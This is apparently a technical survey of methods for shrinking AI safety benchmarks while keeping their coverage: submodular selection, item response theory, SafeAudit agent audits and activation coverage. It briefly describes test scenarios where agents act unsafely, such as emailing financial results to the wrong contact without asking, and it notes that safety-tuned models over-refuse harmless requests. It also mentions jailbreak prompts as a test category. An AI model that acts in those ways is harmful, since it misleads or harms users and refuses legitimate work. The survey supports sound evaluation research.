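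BIG-bench Hard, another subset of BIG-bench, has already had this problem. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that leading models had reached nearly perfect scores on many of the subset's tasks, and it replaces every task with a harder one that tests a similar ability. A subset chosen to separate older models may rank newer ones almost arbitrarily if they all get nearly everything right.

Evaluators can partly check for this by leaving one model out, choosing a subset using the other models' results, and testing the subset on the missing model. *cua-speedrun* (2026) used this check to choose its selection method for tests of agents that operate computers. It then found that the fewest tasks that consistently preserve the ranking of agents were 50 of 295 for the OSWorld benchmark and 52 of 63 for OSWorld2. (The next section covers selecting individual prompts to predict a benchmark's scores.)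 Leaving out one model at a time can't show how a subset will perform on a model much stronger than any tested so far.

A representative subset also has the same biases as its collection. If 90 of 100 benchmarks test mathematics, a proportional subset will also test mostly mathematics. Procaccia and colleagues make the evaluator responsible for ensuring that the full collection measures the right things. This is a serious limitation for someone assembling a safety suite, because existing benchmarks can be plentiful for minor harms and scarce for severe ones, as the mapping to the EU's Code of Practice showed.

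A subset that preserves rankings can also leave out a whole category. Suppose a collection has ten benchmarks on coding and ten on resisting misuse, and both sets rank today's models in the same order. A subset with only coding benchmarks could satisfy both positional definitions perfectly, but it would not reveal that a new model that is excellent at coding is also easy to misuse. Making each category a group with a quota of at least 1 would prevent this.

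## Small prompt sets that reproduce a benchmark's scores

Evaluators can save even more by running a model on selected prompts from a benchmark and using the results to predict its full score. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on this practice, which it calls benchmark compression. Under its definition, a compressed test must use fewer resources than the full one, and its result, either a score or a ranking of models, must be within a chosen error of the full result.

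This definition has no category requirement, so 20 prompts that predict every model's score to within a percentage point meet it even if all 20 are about fraud. A suite that covers every category with one prompt each may still predict scores badly.

A small prompt set can reproduce a benchmark's scores because prompts overlap in what they measure. If the models that fail one prompt nearly always fail another, running both adds little information. Ling and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 20% of the prompts in well-known benchmarks, including MMLU, gave results close to those from the full benchmarks.

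Some methods fix the subset in advance, while adaptive methods choose each prompt based on the model's earlier responses. A fixed subset can be based on the prompts' text, which works even for a new benchmark. It can also be based on earlier models' results, which may allow a smaller subset but requires many full runs of the benchmark first. Ling and colleagues warn that the advantage of using earlier results may shrink when new models are much better than old ones, and they list poor coverage among the main risks of compression.

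### The greedy guarantee for a fixed budget

Many methods define a measure F of how well a set of prompts represents the whole benchmark, then look for the set of k prompts with the highest F. The greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the prompt that raises F the most, comes provably close to the best value if F is submodular. This means that an added element contributes less the larger the set already is. In symbols, whenever A is part of B and j is in neither,

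F(A ∪ {j}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {j}) − F(B).

The number of categories a prompt adds to a suite depends on which categories the suite already covers. A prompt labelled "hate" and "violent crimes" adds two categories to an empty suite, one to a suite that covers only hate, and none to a suite that covers both.

The guarantee also requires that F is zero for the empty set and never falls as the set grows. At any step, adding all the prompts from the best k-prompt set would raise F to at least that set's value. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those prompts would close at least 1/k of the gap to that value by itself, so the greedy pick does too. After k picks, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. The greedy set therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm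 can guarantee a larger share for every such F.

Greedy selection may not reach full coverage within the budget. If some set of k prompts covers all 314 AIR-Bench categories, k greedy picks are guaranteed to cover only 199. In the earlier example with 14 items in two rows, two tests cover everything, but the first two greedy picks cover only 12 items. The algorithm can reach full coverage if it may exceed the budget. With m categories, about k ln m picks are enough to cover them all, which is essentially the set cover guarantee again.

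### Benchmarks that predict other benchmarks

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) applies these ideas to whole benchmarks. Smola estimates the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark. An evaluator then runs a new model on a few benchmarks and predicts its other scores by linear regression.

The May 2026 version of the paper compared two ways of choosing benchmarks, both from information theory. Entropy measures the joint uncertainty of the chosen scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the number of benchmarks is fixed, maximising entropy means maximising log det R_A, where R_A is the matrix of correlations among the chosen benchmarks. For two benchmarks with correlation r, the determinant is 1 − r², so maximising entropy favours uncorrelated benchmarks.

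Mutual information measures how much the chosen scores reveal about the others. If R is the full correlation matrix and R_B the part for the unchosen benchmarks, it equals

½ log(det R_A · det R_B / det R).

Both measures are submodular, but neither meets the other conditions for the 63% guarantee. Mutual information can fall as the set grows, and it reaches 0 when the set includes every benchmark because none are left to predict. For two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.95, it is about 1.16 when one is selected and 0 when both are. Entropy, computed as log det R_A, never rises when a benchmark is added.

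Smola has withdrawn the May version's recommendation to use mutual information for small sets. Mutual information had seemed to beat entropy because rounding errors determined entropy's first pick, for which all benchmarks tie exactly. The advantage disappears with a sensible tie-break.

Smola now argues that neither measure suits the goal. Selecting by entropy adds the benchmark that those already chosen predict worst, but that benchmark may be useless for predicting the others. Selecting by mutual information favours a benchmark that the others predict well, but that benchmark may not predict them.

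The current version recommends facility location, a measure that Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, had applied to the same problem. Each benchmark j gets a credit equal to its correlation with the most similar chosen benchmark, or zero if that correlation is negative, and F is the sum of the credits:

F(A) = Σⱼ maxᵢ∈A max(Rᵢⱼ, 0).

Facility location is named after the problem of deciding where to build a few warehouses so that every customer is close to one. It meets all the conditions for the greedy guarantee. Covering as many items as possible with k tests is a special case of it, so finding the best set is NP-hard in general.

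Smola tested the methods on 11 tables of public results, holding out some models each time. This table shows the share of the variation in the remaining scores that five chosen benchmarks explained. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction was no better than guessing each benchmark's average.

| Collection | Facility location | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
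| 57 MMLU subjects, 5,452 models | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 56 text-embedding tasks, 263 models | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, 118 models | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 49 benchmarks from papers and model documentation, 83 models | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.30 | 0.12 |

Across the 11 tables, facility location was never significantly worse than the two information measures or random choice, and it was significantly better than each of them in about half the comparisons. In the last collection above, too few models share benchmarks to estimate the correlations, and no method significantly beat random choice.

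For MMLU, facility location always picked the same five subjects: professional psychology, miscellaneous, elementary mathematics, college mathematics and abstract algebra. Professional psychology was the best predictor of 27 other subjects. The five include none of MMLU's law or medicine subjects. That doesn't matter for predicting scores, but the set would fail a rule that required a question from every field.

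Selecting a benchmark unrelated to all the others always adds exactly 1 to the facility location value, because the benchmark gets credit only for covering itself. The greedy algorithm therefore selects it only when no other candidate adds more, whereas maximizing entropy tends to select it early. In a safety suite, that benchmark may be the only test of some rare and serious harm, so entropy could cover more of the required categories even though it predicts scores worse.

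Smola also tested selections that ignored a whole group of related benchmarks. For the text-embedding tasks and the nine-leaderboard collection, these selections predicted the missing group's scores no better than randomly chosen benchmarks did. Smola suggests starting with any mandatory benchmarks and letting the algorithm add others, which keeps the measure submodular.

### Choosing prompts by their text

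Smola uses correlations that require scores from many models. Yao and colleagues instead choose individual prompts by their text, so their method also works for benchmarks that nobody has run yet. They call the chosen set a coreset, a small subset that stands in for a full dataset.

A language model turns each prompt, together with its reference answer or grading details, into a vector called an embedding. Similar texts get vectors that point in similar directions, so the similarity of two prompts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, or zero if the cosine is negative. Yao and colleagues also set the similarity to zero for prompts from different benchmarks. They then run the greedy algorithm on facility location, with prompts in place of benchmarks. They keep only each prompt's strongest similarities, because otherwise the first few picks would resemble almost every prompt and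 later picks would add little.

To test the coresets, the researchers collected results for 18 models on 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks, which cover tool use by agents, coding, instruction following, knowledge, and mathematics. About 4% of the 1.1 million results were missing and had to be estimated. The researchers used results from 12 models at a time to tune the number of similarities to keep, and results from the other six to test the outcome.

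| Method | Overall error, 80 prompts | Error by area, 80 prompts | Overall error, 200 prompts | Error by area, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Random choice | 8.4% | 21.3% | 7.9% | 17.4% |
| Hardest prompts | 69.3% | 69.2% | 67.8% | 68.4% |

The errors are relative to the true score. The overall error is smaller than the error by area because an overestimate in coding, say, can cancel an underestimate in mathematics. Someone who saw only the overall error would greatly overestimate how accurately 80 prompts measure a model's abilities.

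Missing a benchmark doesn't directly worsen either figure for a coreset, because Yao and colleagues leave benchmarks with no chosen prompts out of the averages. A set of 80 prompts could include two from each of the 35 benchmarks, but the method doesn't require even one. Every prompt in the full collection counts equally in F, so a benchmark with 30 prompts can add at most 30 to a total that could reach 61,498. The greedy algorithm may therefore skip small benchmarks.

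### Prompts that are far apart

Another way to remove redundancy is to forbid choosing two prompts that are too similar. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) also turns prompts into vectors, then links any two prompts whose vectors are closer than a threshold. It looks for the largest set of prompts with no links between them, which is called a maximum independent set.

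Finding a largest independent set, meaning a largest set of prompts with no links between them, is NP-hard because it is equivalent to finding a smallest vertex cover, a smallest set of prompts that touches every link. A set of prompts has no links inside it exactly when the remaining prompts touch every link, so the prompts outside a smallest vertex cover form a largest independent set. Using embeddings to define the links doesn't make the problem easier in general, because embeddings with enough dimensions can produce any network. For example, the vectors of linked prompts can be at slightly less than a right angle, and all other pairs at exactly a right angle.

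The goal of this problem is to find the largest set that obeys a rule, whereas a minimum suite is the smallest set that covers every required category. Every prompt outside a maximum independent set is close to some prompt in it, because otherwise it could be added. In that sense the set covers the whole benchmark, but it may contain more prompts than necessary. Suppose one prompt is close to ten others that are far from one another. The maximum independent set contains the ten, although the single prompt is close to them all. Finding the fewest prompts such that every other prompt is close to one of them is a set cover problem.

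Kjorvezir and colleagues used four solvers on benchmarks of 446 to 1,000 prompts. Although the problem is NP-hard, the exact solver CPLEX took only 30 seconds to two minutes for 1,000 prompts. A greedy method that repeatedly selects the prompt with the fewest links and removes its neighbours took less than a second. Two randomised search methods took up to ten minutes.

They then compared how the subsets and the full benchmarks ranked 66 models, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. With strict definitions of "close", the subsets left out 64% to 82% of the prompts, and their rankings had correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 with those of the full benchmarks. With the loosest definitions, the correlations fell to between 0.67 and 0.81.

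On average, random subsets of the same size matched the full ranking slightly better than the independent sets did. But the independent sets were more evenly spread across subject categories than 92% to 99% of the random subsets, even though the method doesn't use category labels. In one example, 281 prompts replaced 1,000 from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The share of mathematics prompts fell from 12.5% to 6.4%, while biology rose from 5.9% to 11.7%.

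Balancing the subjects in a subset can make its ranking agree less with the full benchmark's. If the full benchmark has twice as much mathematics as biology, mathematical ability counts for more in its ranking. A subset that evens out the subjects measures a different mix of abilities, which may be what the tester wants.

### Item response theory

Exam designers use item response theory to work out how much each question reveals about a student. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, treat AI models as the students and safety prompts as the questions. Each model has a safety level θ, and each prompt has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability that the model responds safely is

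P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The probability is 50% when θ equals b. The discrimination determines how sharply the probability rises as θ increases. Spagliardi and colleagues estimate these quantities from the results of models that have already run the full benchmark.

A prompt's Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), measures how much the prompt reveals about a model's θ. For a prompt with a = 2, this is 1 when θ equals b. When θ is three units above b, the model is almost certain to pass, and the information drops to about 0.01. An adaptive test starts with a rough estimate of θ, runs the most informative prompt for that estimate, updates the estimate and repeats. This procedure comes from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which used it to test capability.

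The simplest way to choose a fixed subset is to add up each prompt's information over all the earlier models and take the k prompts with the highest totals. This is easy to compute because it requires only sorting. Spagliardi and colleagues usually got better results from a greedy method that also accounts for how precisely the prompts already chosen measure each model.

They studied six safety benchmarks, including AIR-Bench 2024, for which they had results from 82 models. They repeatedly set aside ten models at random, fitted the theory to the others, and checked how closely a small test's ranking of those ten matched the full benchmark's. Their target was a rank correlation of 0.9. A ranking of ten models can meet that target even with two swaps between models two places apart.

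### How many categories the small test can reach

Spagliardi and colleagues reported savings of up to 99.7% on AIR-Bench for adaptive selection and 99.0% for a fixed subset in an abstract presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and their full paper gives higher figures. Each of AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts belongs to one specific category, so a test can't cover more categories than it has prompts.

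| Version | Selection | Saving | Prompts run | Categories covered, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML abstract | Adaptive | 99.7% | About 17 | 17 of 314 |
| ICML abstract | Fixed | 99.0% | About 57 | 57 of 314 |
| Full paper | Adaptive | 99.9% | 6 | 6 of 314 |
| Full paper | Fixed | 99.8% | About 11 | 11 of 314 |

With 17 prompts, the test misses at least 297 categories. An adaptive test may give different models different prompts, so a group of models could together cover more categories, but each model is still tested on at most 17. A test that covers all 314 needs at least 5.5% of the benchmark's prompts, so it can cut the number of prompts by at most 94.5%.

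If a model starts to fail every prompt in a category that has 18 prompts but otherwise behaves as before, its full AIR-Bench score falls by only 0.3 percentage points, which might not change its rank. A small test could therefore reproduce the full benchmark's ranking perfectly without detecting the failure. A test of 17 prompts drawn at random would have only a 5% chance of including one from that category. The failure would be clear from the full benchmark's results by category, but not from its overall score.

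Prompts that every model passes also matter differently for ranking and for safety testing. They can't help rank the models, so Spagliardi and colleagues discard them when building fixed subsets. But a safety tester would be alarmed if a new model failed a prompt that every earlier model had passed. The difference matters more for some benchmarks, such as a set of adversarial conversations from Anthropic on which 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time.

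AIR-Bench is also unusually easy to compress. With 38 prompts, the adaptive method reached a rank correlation of 0.94, and random choice reached 0.93. On three other benchmarks, the adaptive method reached the 0.9 target with savings of 80% to 95%. On HarmBench, it was no better than random choice. On SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions, random choice reached the target with about 556 questions, but the adaptive method had not reached it with 3,000.

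The estimates behind these tests depend on which AI models the tester used to fit them, and a small group can give unstable results. When Yao and colleagues fitted a related statistical model to different sets of 12 AI models, the estimated similarities between prompts changed substantially for many benchmarks. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how many AI models are needed to support claims based on such estimates and how to check those claims.

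### Whether safety is one quantity

The formula gives each model a single safety level, although a model can reliably refuse violent requests and still spread falsehoods. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the single-level assumption in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using eight safety benchmarks, 5,255 prompts and 192 models. They estimated a separate level for each model on each benchmark and looked for common factors behind those levels.

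One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. The three were labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, so a model's rank on one is a poor predictor of its rank on the other. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a model could get a higher overall safety score while becoming less useful.

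Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore built a fixed 25-prompt test for each of the three factors. Together, the tests use less than 2% of the prompts. For several individual benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen prompts were enough to recover the full benchmark's score.

The three factors describe how today's models differ from one another, so there may be more than three kinds of harm to test. If all 192 models behave alike in some category, that category contributes nothing to any factor, however serious the harm.

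*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) develops a theory of what a set of benchmarks can miss. It starts with the set's effective dimension, which measures how many independent things the benchmarks test. The correlation matrix of k benchmarks has k eigenvalues, which add up to k and show how much models' scores vary in each of k uncorrelated directions. The effective dimension is k² divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Twelve unrelated benchmarks have an effective dimension of 12, and twelve that always agree have an effective dimension of 1. Three unrelated groups of four identical benchmarks have three eigenvalues of 4, so their effective dimension is 144/48 = 3.

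Wang found that a real set of 12 benchmarks had an effective dimension of 2.1 across 295 models but 4.8 among the top half. The full group includes weak models that do badly at everything, so one or two benchmarks predict much of the rest. The best models differ in more varied ways. A compression method tested on a wide range of models may therefore be worse at comparing the best ones than its results suggest.

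In Wang's theory, each model's abilities form a convex shape, and each benchmark measures the shape's width in one direction. Two shapes can have the same widths in all the measured directions and still differ. With m benchmarks and effective dimension d, the largest possible difference within the space the benchmarks measure shrinks roughly in proportion to m^(−1/(d−1)). Halving that difference takes twice as many benchmarks when d is 2 and 16 times as many when d is 5. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind doesn't reduce differences outside that space.

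Wang's numerical estimates of this blind spot are less convincing. For the 12 benchmarks, the estimated upper limit on the difference is 27.6, but the theory places every shape inside a ball of radius 7.3, so no two can be more than 14.6 apart. The estimate therefore rules nothing out and can't show that the ranking is unreliable.

A simpler experiment provides better evidence. Wang split the 12 benchmarks at random into two sets of six, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, a different model came first on each set. Some of these differences would arise by chance when models are closely matched, but the choice of benchmarks clearly affects which model comes first.

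Wang also uses a greedy algorithm to choose benchmarks and finds that seven of the 12 are enough for 90% coverage. Coverage here refers to covering the directions in which models' scores vary, not categories on a list.

### Adding a coverage rule

A tester who wants both a reliable ranking and full coverage can consider only suites that cover every category, and look among them for one that ranks models more reliably. Suppose each prompt has one label and the suite needs one prompt per category. If the tester scores suites by total Fisher information, the best suite consists of the most informative prompt from each category, and a program can find it in a single pass through the benchmark. If the tester uses facility location instead, finding the best such suite is harder, but the greedy algorithm guarantees at least half of the best possible value.

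The number of prompts needed for coverage depends on how detailed the categories are. Covering AIR-Bench's 45 third-level categories takes only 45 prompts, 99.2% fewer than the full benchmark. The fixed subset in the ICML abstract has about 57 prompts, so a test of that length could cover all 45 categories. Covering all 314 specific categories takes more than five times as many prompts as that subset.

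Choosing prompts for coverage may not make score prediction much worse, because accuracy also depends on the prediction method. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao found in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) that existing compression methods improved greatly when they used a better regression method to predict the full score from results on the subset. A tester could choose prompts by category and then use regression to correct for the mix, but the predictions would need checking on models left out of the fitting.

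## Agent safety tests where the list of failures is open-ended

The covering problems in the earlier sections start from a list of things to cover, but nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI agent can cause harm, because an agent can combine its tools in so many ways and situations. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared 40 benchmarks and found that they assume different threats and cover overlapping but incomplete sets of risks. They also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and found no detectable agreement among the four rankings. Some of that disagreement may be legitimate, since the four benchmarks don't all test the same kind of risk.

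In March 2026, Chen, Yan and colleagues at Purdue University presented SafeAudit in *Who Tests the Testers*. SafeAudit generates new tests for an agent and estimates how many of the failures they expose would have been missed by an existing benchmark.

### Generating workflows and scenarios

The agent receives an instruction, sees the state of its environment (such as an inbox) and makes a series of tool calls. A second language model, the judge, then labels the calls safe or unsafe. The calls themselves cause the harm. For example, a payment to an out-of-date account number is harmful regardless of what the agent writes to the user afterwards.

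SafeAudit first has a language model read descriptions of the available tools and propose 25 patterns of failure. Each pattern is a chain of roughly three to five tool calls in which one step produces something ambiguous, outdated or deceptive and a later step relies on it. The model then turns each pattern into 20 test cases, for a total of 500, varying who the user is and how much the user leaves to the agent.

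Most of the users in these scenarios mean no harm. In one example, a user asks an email agent to forward the third-quarter financial results to "the billing head". The agent finds the email and searches the contacts, which returns two people, one inside the company and one an outside contractor. It sends the message to the first without asking the user which one they meant.

### Defining a new failure

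Two test cases can look quite different but expose the same weakness. Chen and colleagues therefore count a failure as new if no safety rule distilled from the existing benchmark prevents it.

SafeAudit gets the rules by having a language model read each case in the benchmark and write one rule, starting with "MUST" or "MUST NOT", that should prevent that failure. Many of these rules overlap, so SafeAudit shortens the list with the greedy algorithm for set cover. The items to cover are the benchmark's cases, and each rule covers the cases that the agent handles safely once the rule is in its instructions. People then remove any rules that are still redundant, which leaves 7 to 20 rules per environment.

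The greedy step removes rules but none of the 500 generated tests. Finding the exact minimum number of rules would probably be easy, because most of the environments have only 20 to 50 benchmark cases, with one candidate rule for each. But it wouldn't make the audit more accurate. A rule that is redundant for the benchmark's own cases might still stop some of the generated ones, so discarding it can make the benchmark look less complete than it is.

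SafeAudit then goes through the rules one by one and removes every generated case that the agent now handles safely. The uncovered rate is the fraction of generated cases that are still unsafe after the last rule.

### What the audit found

Chen and colleagues audited three benchmarks in four environments each, using three inexpensive models as the agent. Agent-SafetyBench covers everyday tasks, AgentHarm covers harmful requests, and ToolSafety covers the misuse of external tools. They compared SafeAudit with SIRAJ, the method from the first section that starts from seven risk categories, and with DirectGen, which asks a language model to list ways the agent could fail. Each method was limited to 500 cases per environment. The table shows the average uncovered rate over the four environments and three models.

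| Benchmark | DirectGen | SIRAJ | SafeAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 17% | 28% | 46% |
| AgentHarm | 5% | 10% | 13% |
| ToolSafety | 18% | 28% | 35% |

SafeAudit had the highest rate in 31 of the 36 combinations of environment and model. The paper's main result is that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered. The average over all 36 combinations is 31%, but every AgentHarm combination was below 20%. These percentages are shares of the tests SafeAudit generated, not of all unsafe patterns, because nobody knows how many unsafe patterns there are.

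A separate analysis tested whether the surviving failures were new. GPT-5-mini labelled each case with a mechanism (such as ambiguity or outdated information), the stage at which the agent went wrong, and a short description of what distinguished the right action from the wrong one. A case counted as new if the benchmark had no case with an equivalent combination. In most environments, more than half of the surviving failures were new by this definition, and the paper's overall estimate is that about 11% of patterns are new. Many failures that counted as new because none of the benchmark's rules prevented them were therefore of a kind the benchmark already contained.

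### How much the measure depends on its parts

The uncovered rate depends heavily on which tests the auditor generates. In the Agent-SafetyBench email environment, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the rate was 32% with DirectGen's tests, 40% with SIRAJ's and 56% with SafeAudit's. SafeAudit's prompt includes an instruction to discard patterns that simple rules would easily block. DirectGen's prompt has no such instruction, so part of SafeAudit's lead may come from directly requesting tests that raise the uncovered rate.

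The rate also depends on the agent. In five Agent-SafetyBench environments, it averaged 9% for GPT-5 and 39% for Qwen3-32B, so a benchmark can look fairly complete for one model and badly incomplete for another.

Changing the judge had a smaller effect. The main judge, a small model trained for the task, is 91.5% accurate. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4.1 in four environments, SafeAudit still beat DirectGen in all of them, but its lead in the email environment fell from 25 percentage points to 12.

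Rewording the rules could also change the uncovered rate, even if the benchmark stays the same. A rule such as "MUST verify all data" was too vague to change the agent's behaviour. In the email example, either "MUST NOT send financial documents outside the company" or "MUST ask the user when a search returns several people" would prevent the failure, but only the second would also help an agent that has to choose between two doctors with similar names.

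Chen and colleagues also shuffled the order of the rules in four environments. The standard deviation of the uncovered rate was between 5 and 9 percentage points, which they consider low. In the travel environment it was 9 points, more than SafeAudit's 5-point lead over SIRAJ there with the same agent. The paper's pseudocode adds each rule to the original instructions separately, so the order should not matter if results are repeatable, because a case survives only if it fails under every rule. Either each rule was added on top of the earlier ones during the experiments, or some of the variation was chance.

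Chance can also distort the measure. Suppose an agent acts unsafely on a test in 90% of runs, whatever the rules. SafeAudit drops the test after its first safe result, so the test has a 48% chance of remaining after seven rules but only 12% after 20. A benchmark with a longer list of rules could therefore look more complete by chance alone. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt with no failures in a finite number of runs can still have a failure rate above zero.

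The rules might also have made the agents refuse everything, which would count as safe. To check, Chen and colleagues gave the agents 25 harmless tasks per environment, with and without the rules. The success rate was about 5 percentage points lower on average with the rules, so widespread refusal doesn't explain the results.

They don't claim to measure absolute completeness, because the number of possible unsafe interactions is unlimited. Instead, they plot the uncovered rate as the number of tests rises from 10 to 100. The rate climbs and then levels off, which they interpret as progress towards broader coverage. But the rate is a share of the tests, so a rise means only that the rules fail on later tests more often than on earlier ones. If every test exposed a different new failure, the curve would be flat at 100% from the start. Checking whether new failures were running out would require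 counting distinct failures.

### Coverage items from inside the model

A tester can list parts of the model instead of failures and require the suite to activate them. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. The list of neurons is finite, and a program can check which ones the suite activates. In three networks that recognise handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons.

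Later work cast doubt on whether this was worth covering. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported the result in its title, and *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that coverage was a poor indicator of how many faults a test set reveals. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed an earlier finding that generating tests to raise coverage is less effective than using the network's gradients to search for errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers and still listed the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

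RACC, the method from the first section that measures coverage of a language model's activations, tries to keep only the activity related to safety. Wei and colleagues use 100 harmful prompts, balanced across categories, to find the 64 main directions in the activations of four middle layers. If h(x) is the activation vector for prompt x, μ is the average over the 100 prompts and v is one of the directions, the prompt's score in that direction is

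f(x) = v · (h(x) − μ).

The simplest of RACC's six criteria counts a direction as covered if at least one prompt in the suite scores above 5 on it. Another requires that, for each of the 2,016 pairs of directions, at least one prompt scores above 2.5 on both, much like pairwise testing of settings. The others use the strongest directions for each prompt, different levels of activation, and clusters of similar prompts.

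Wei and colleagues tested RACC on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They took a set of harmful prompts, added more prompts of various kinds, and measured how much the coverage scores rose. This table compares the average of RACC's six criteria with the average of five neuron-based criteria. SorryBench and ORBench are collections of harmful prompts, and jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse.

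| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Rewordings of harmful prompts | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

Harmless prompts raised the neuron-based scores most, which makes those scores nearly useless for judging a safety suite. Harmless prompts hardly changed RACC's scores. When a suite of 100 prompts drew on ten categories of harm instead of two, RACC's scores rose by 52% and the neuron-based scores rose by 1%.

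RACC's list still depends on the 100 prompts chosen at the start. When Wei and colleagues drew those prompts from two categories and tested suites from two others, those suites scored 25% lower than suites from the original two. A harm missing from the starting prompts may therefore add little to the score even if the suite tests it well. The directions also don't separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. In one model, the prompt that added most to the pair criterion, covering 276 pairs, was an ordinary question about protecting user data from hackers.

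Choosing the fewest prompts that satisfy RACC's simplest criterion is an ordinary set cover problem once the model, starting prompts, thresholds and pool of candidate prompts are fixed. If no prompt covers more than 276 pairs, covering all 2,016 takes at least eight prompts. But some pairs may be impossible to cover, and a different model has different directions and so a different minimum. The method also needs access to a model's activations, which outside testers of closed models don't have. The largest model Wei and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on the most capable models.

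### Why the minimum is undefined

SafeAudit can generate any number of tests, but it has no complete list of the failures they should expose. Without that list, finding the smallest suite that exposes every unsafe pattern is not a well-defined computational problem. It is neither NP-hard nor easy, because those terms apply only to problems with defined inputs and correct answers.

For agents, nothing settles whether sending a report to the wrong contact and booking the wrong doctor are two failures or one. This problem differs from having an infinite list, such as the paths through a program with a loop, which are well defined even when no finite suite covers them.

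SafeAudit's analysis labels new failures by mechanism, stage, and a third label written as free text. The five mechanisms and four stages give 20 combinations. If every test has one combination and all 20 are possible, the smallest suite that covers them has 20 tests. Adding the third label makes the list open-ended once a language model can invent new values for it.

The rules could also serve as a finite list, with a test counted as exercising a rule if the agent fails the test without the rule and passes with it. With 20 rules and 50 tests, the table method from the section on software test suites would find the smallest suite in about 50 million steps, which takes seconds on a laptop. But that suite would preserve what the benchmark already covers, and SafeAudit is meant to find what the benchmark misses.

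### Estimating the chance of a new failure

A tester without a complete list of failures can still estimate how likely the next run is to reveal a new kind. *STADS* (2018) applies a method from ecology to software testing, treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. To estimate the chance that the next test reveals a new species, the Good–Turing method divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 1,000 agent runs produced 12 kinds of failure that each appeared once, the estimated chance is about 1.2%, and the tester should expect to need about 83 more runs to see a new kind.

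*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to developers who check the results as they go and stop testing when the risk looks low enough. The method works for several definitions of a new failure. One of them, close to SafeAudit's, counts a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes wouldn't prevent it.

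Their method works like repeated bets that the next run will show no new failure. The odds are set so that a gambler breaks even on average if the chance of a new failure is u, and loses on average if it is higher. In either case, the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount. If it does reach that amount, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a new failure is below u. With the largest possible bet and u = 1%, each run without a new failure multiplies the money by 1.01, so 302 such runs in a row are enough. The actual method spreads the money over many bet sizes and starting times, so it generally needs more runs than that, but the developer can check the result after every run.

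This gives a developer a reason to stop testing without a complete list of failures. The tests must be drawn at random from the tasks that users will give the agent, or differ from those tasks in a known way. SafeAudit deliberately looks for difficult cases, so its tests can't simply be used as that sample. New failures could also be severe even if they are unlikely.

### Making the list finite

The results on software testing suggest how to define a minimum suite for an agent, although none of the work above does so. The first step is to replace the open-ended list of failures with a finite one. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) takes its list from the program that defines a group of cooperating agents. A suite must reach every agent, use every permitted tool, test every forbidden use of a tool, and exercise every route by which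 one agent can hand a conversation to another.

One of their examples is an airline's customer service system. A first agent passes users either to an agent that answers questions or to one that changes seats, and each of those can pass them back. The 13 items to cover are three agents, two permitted tool uses, four forbidden tool uses and four handovers. Their generator rarely combines items and would produce at least ten tests. In principle, a single conversation could cover all nine items that don't involve forbidden tool uses if the user asks a question, returns to the first agent, changes a seat and returns again.

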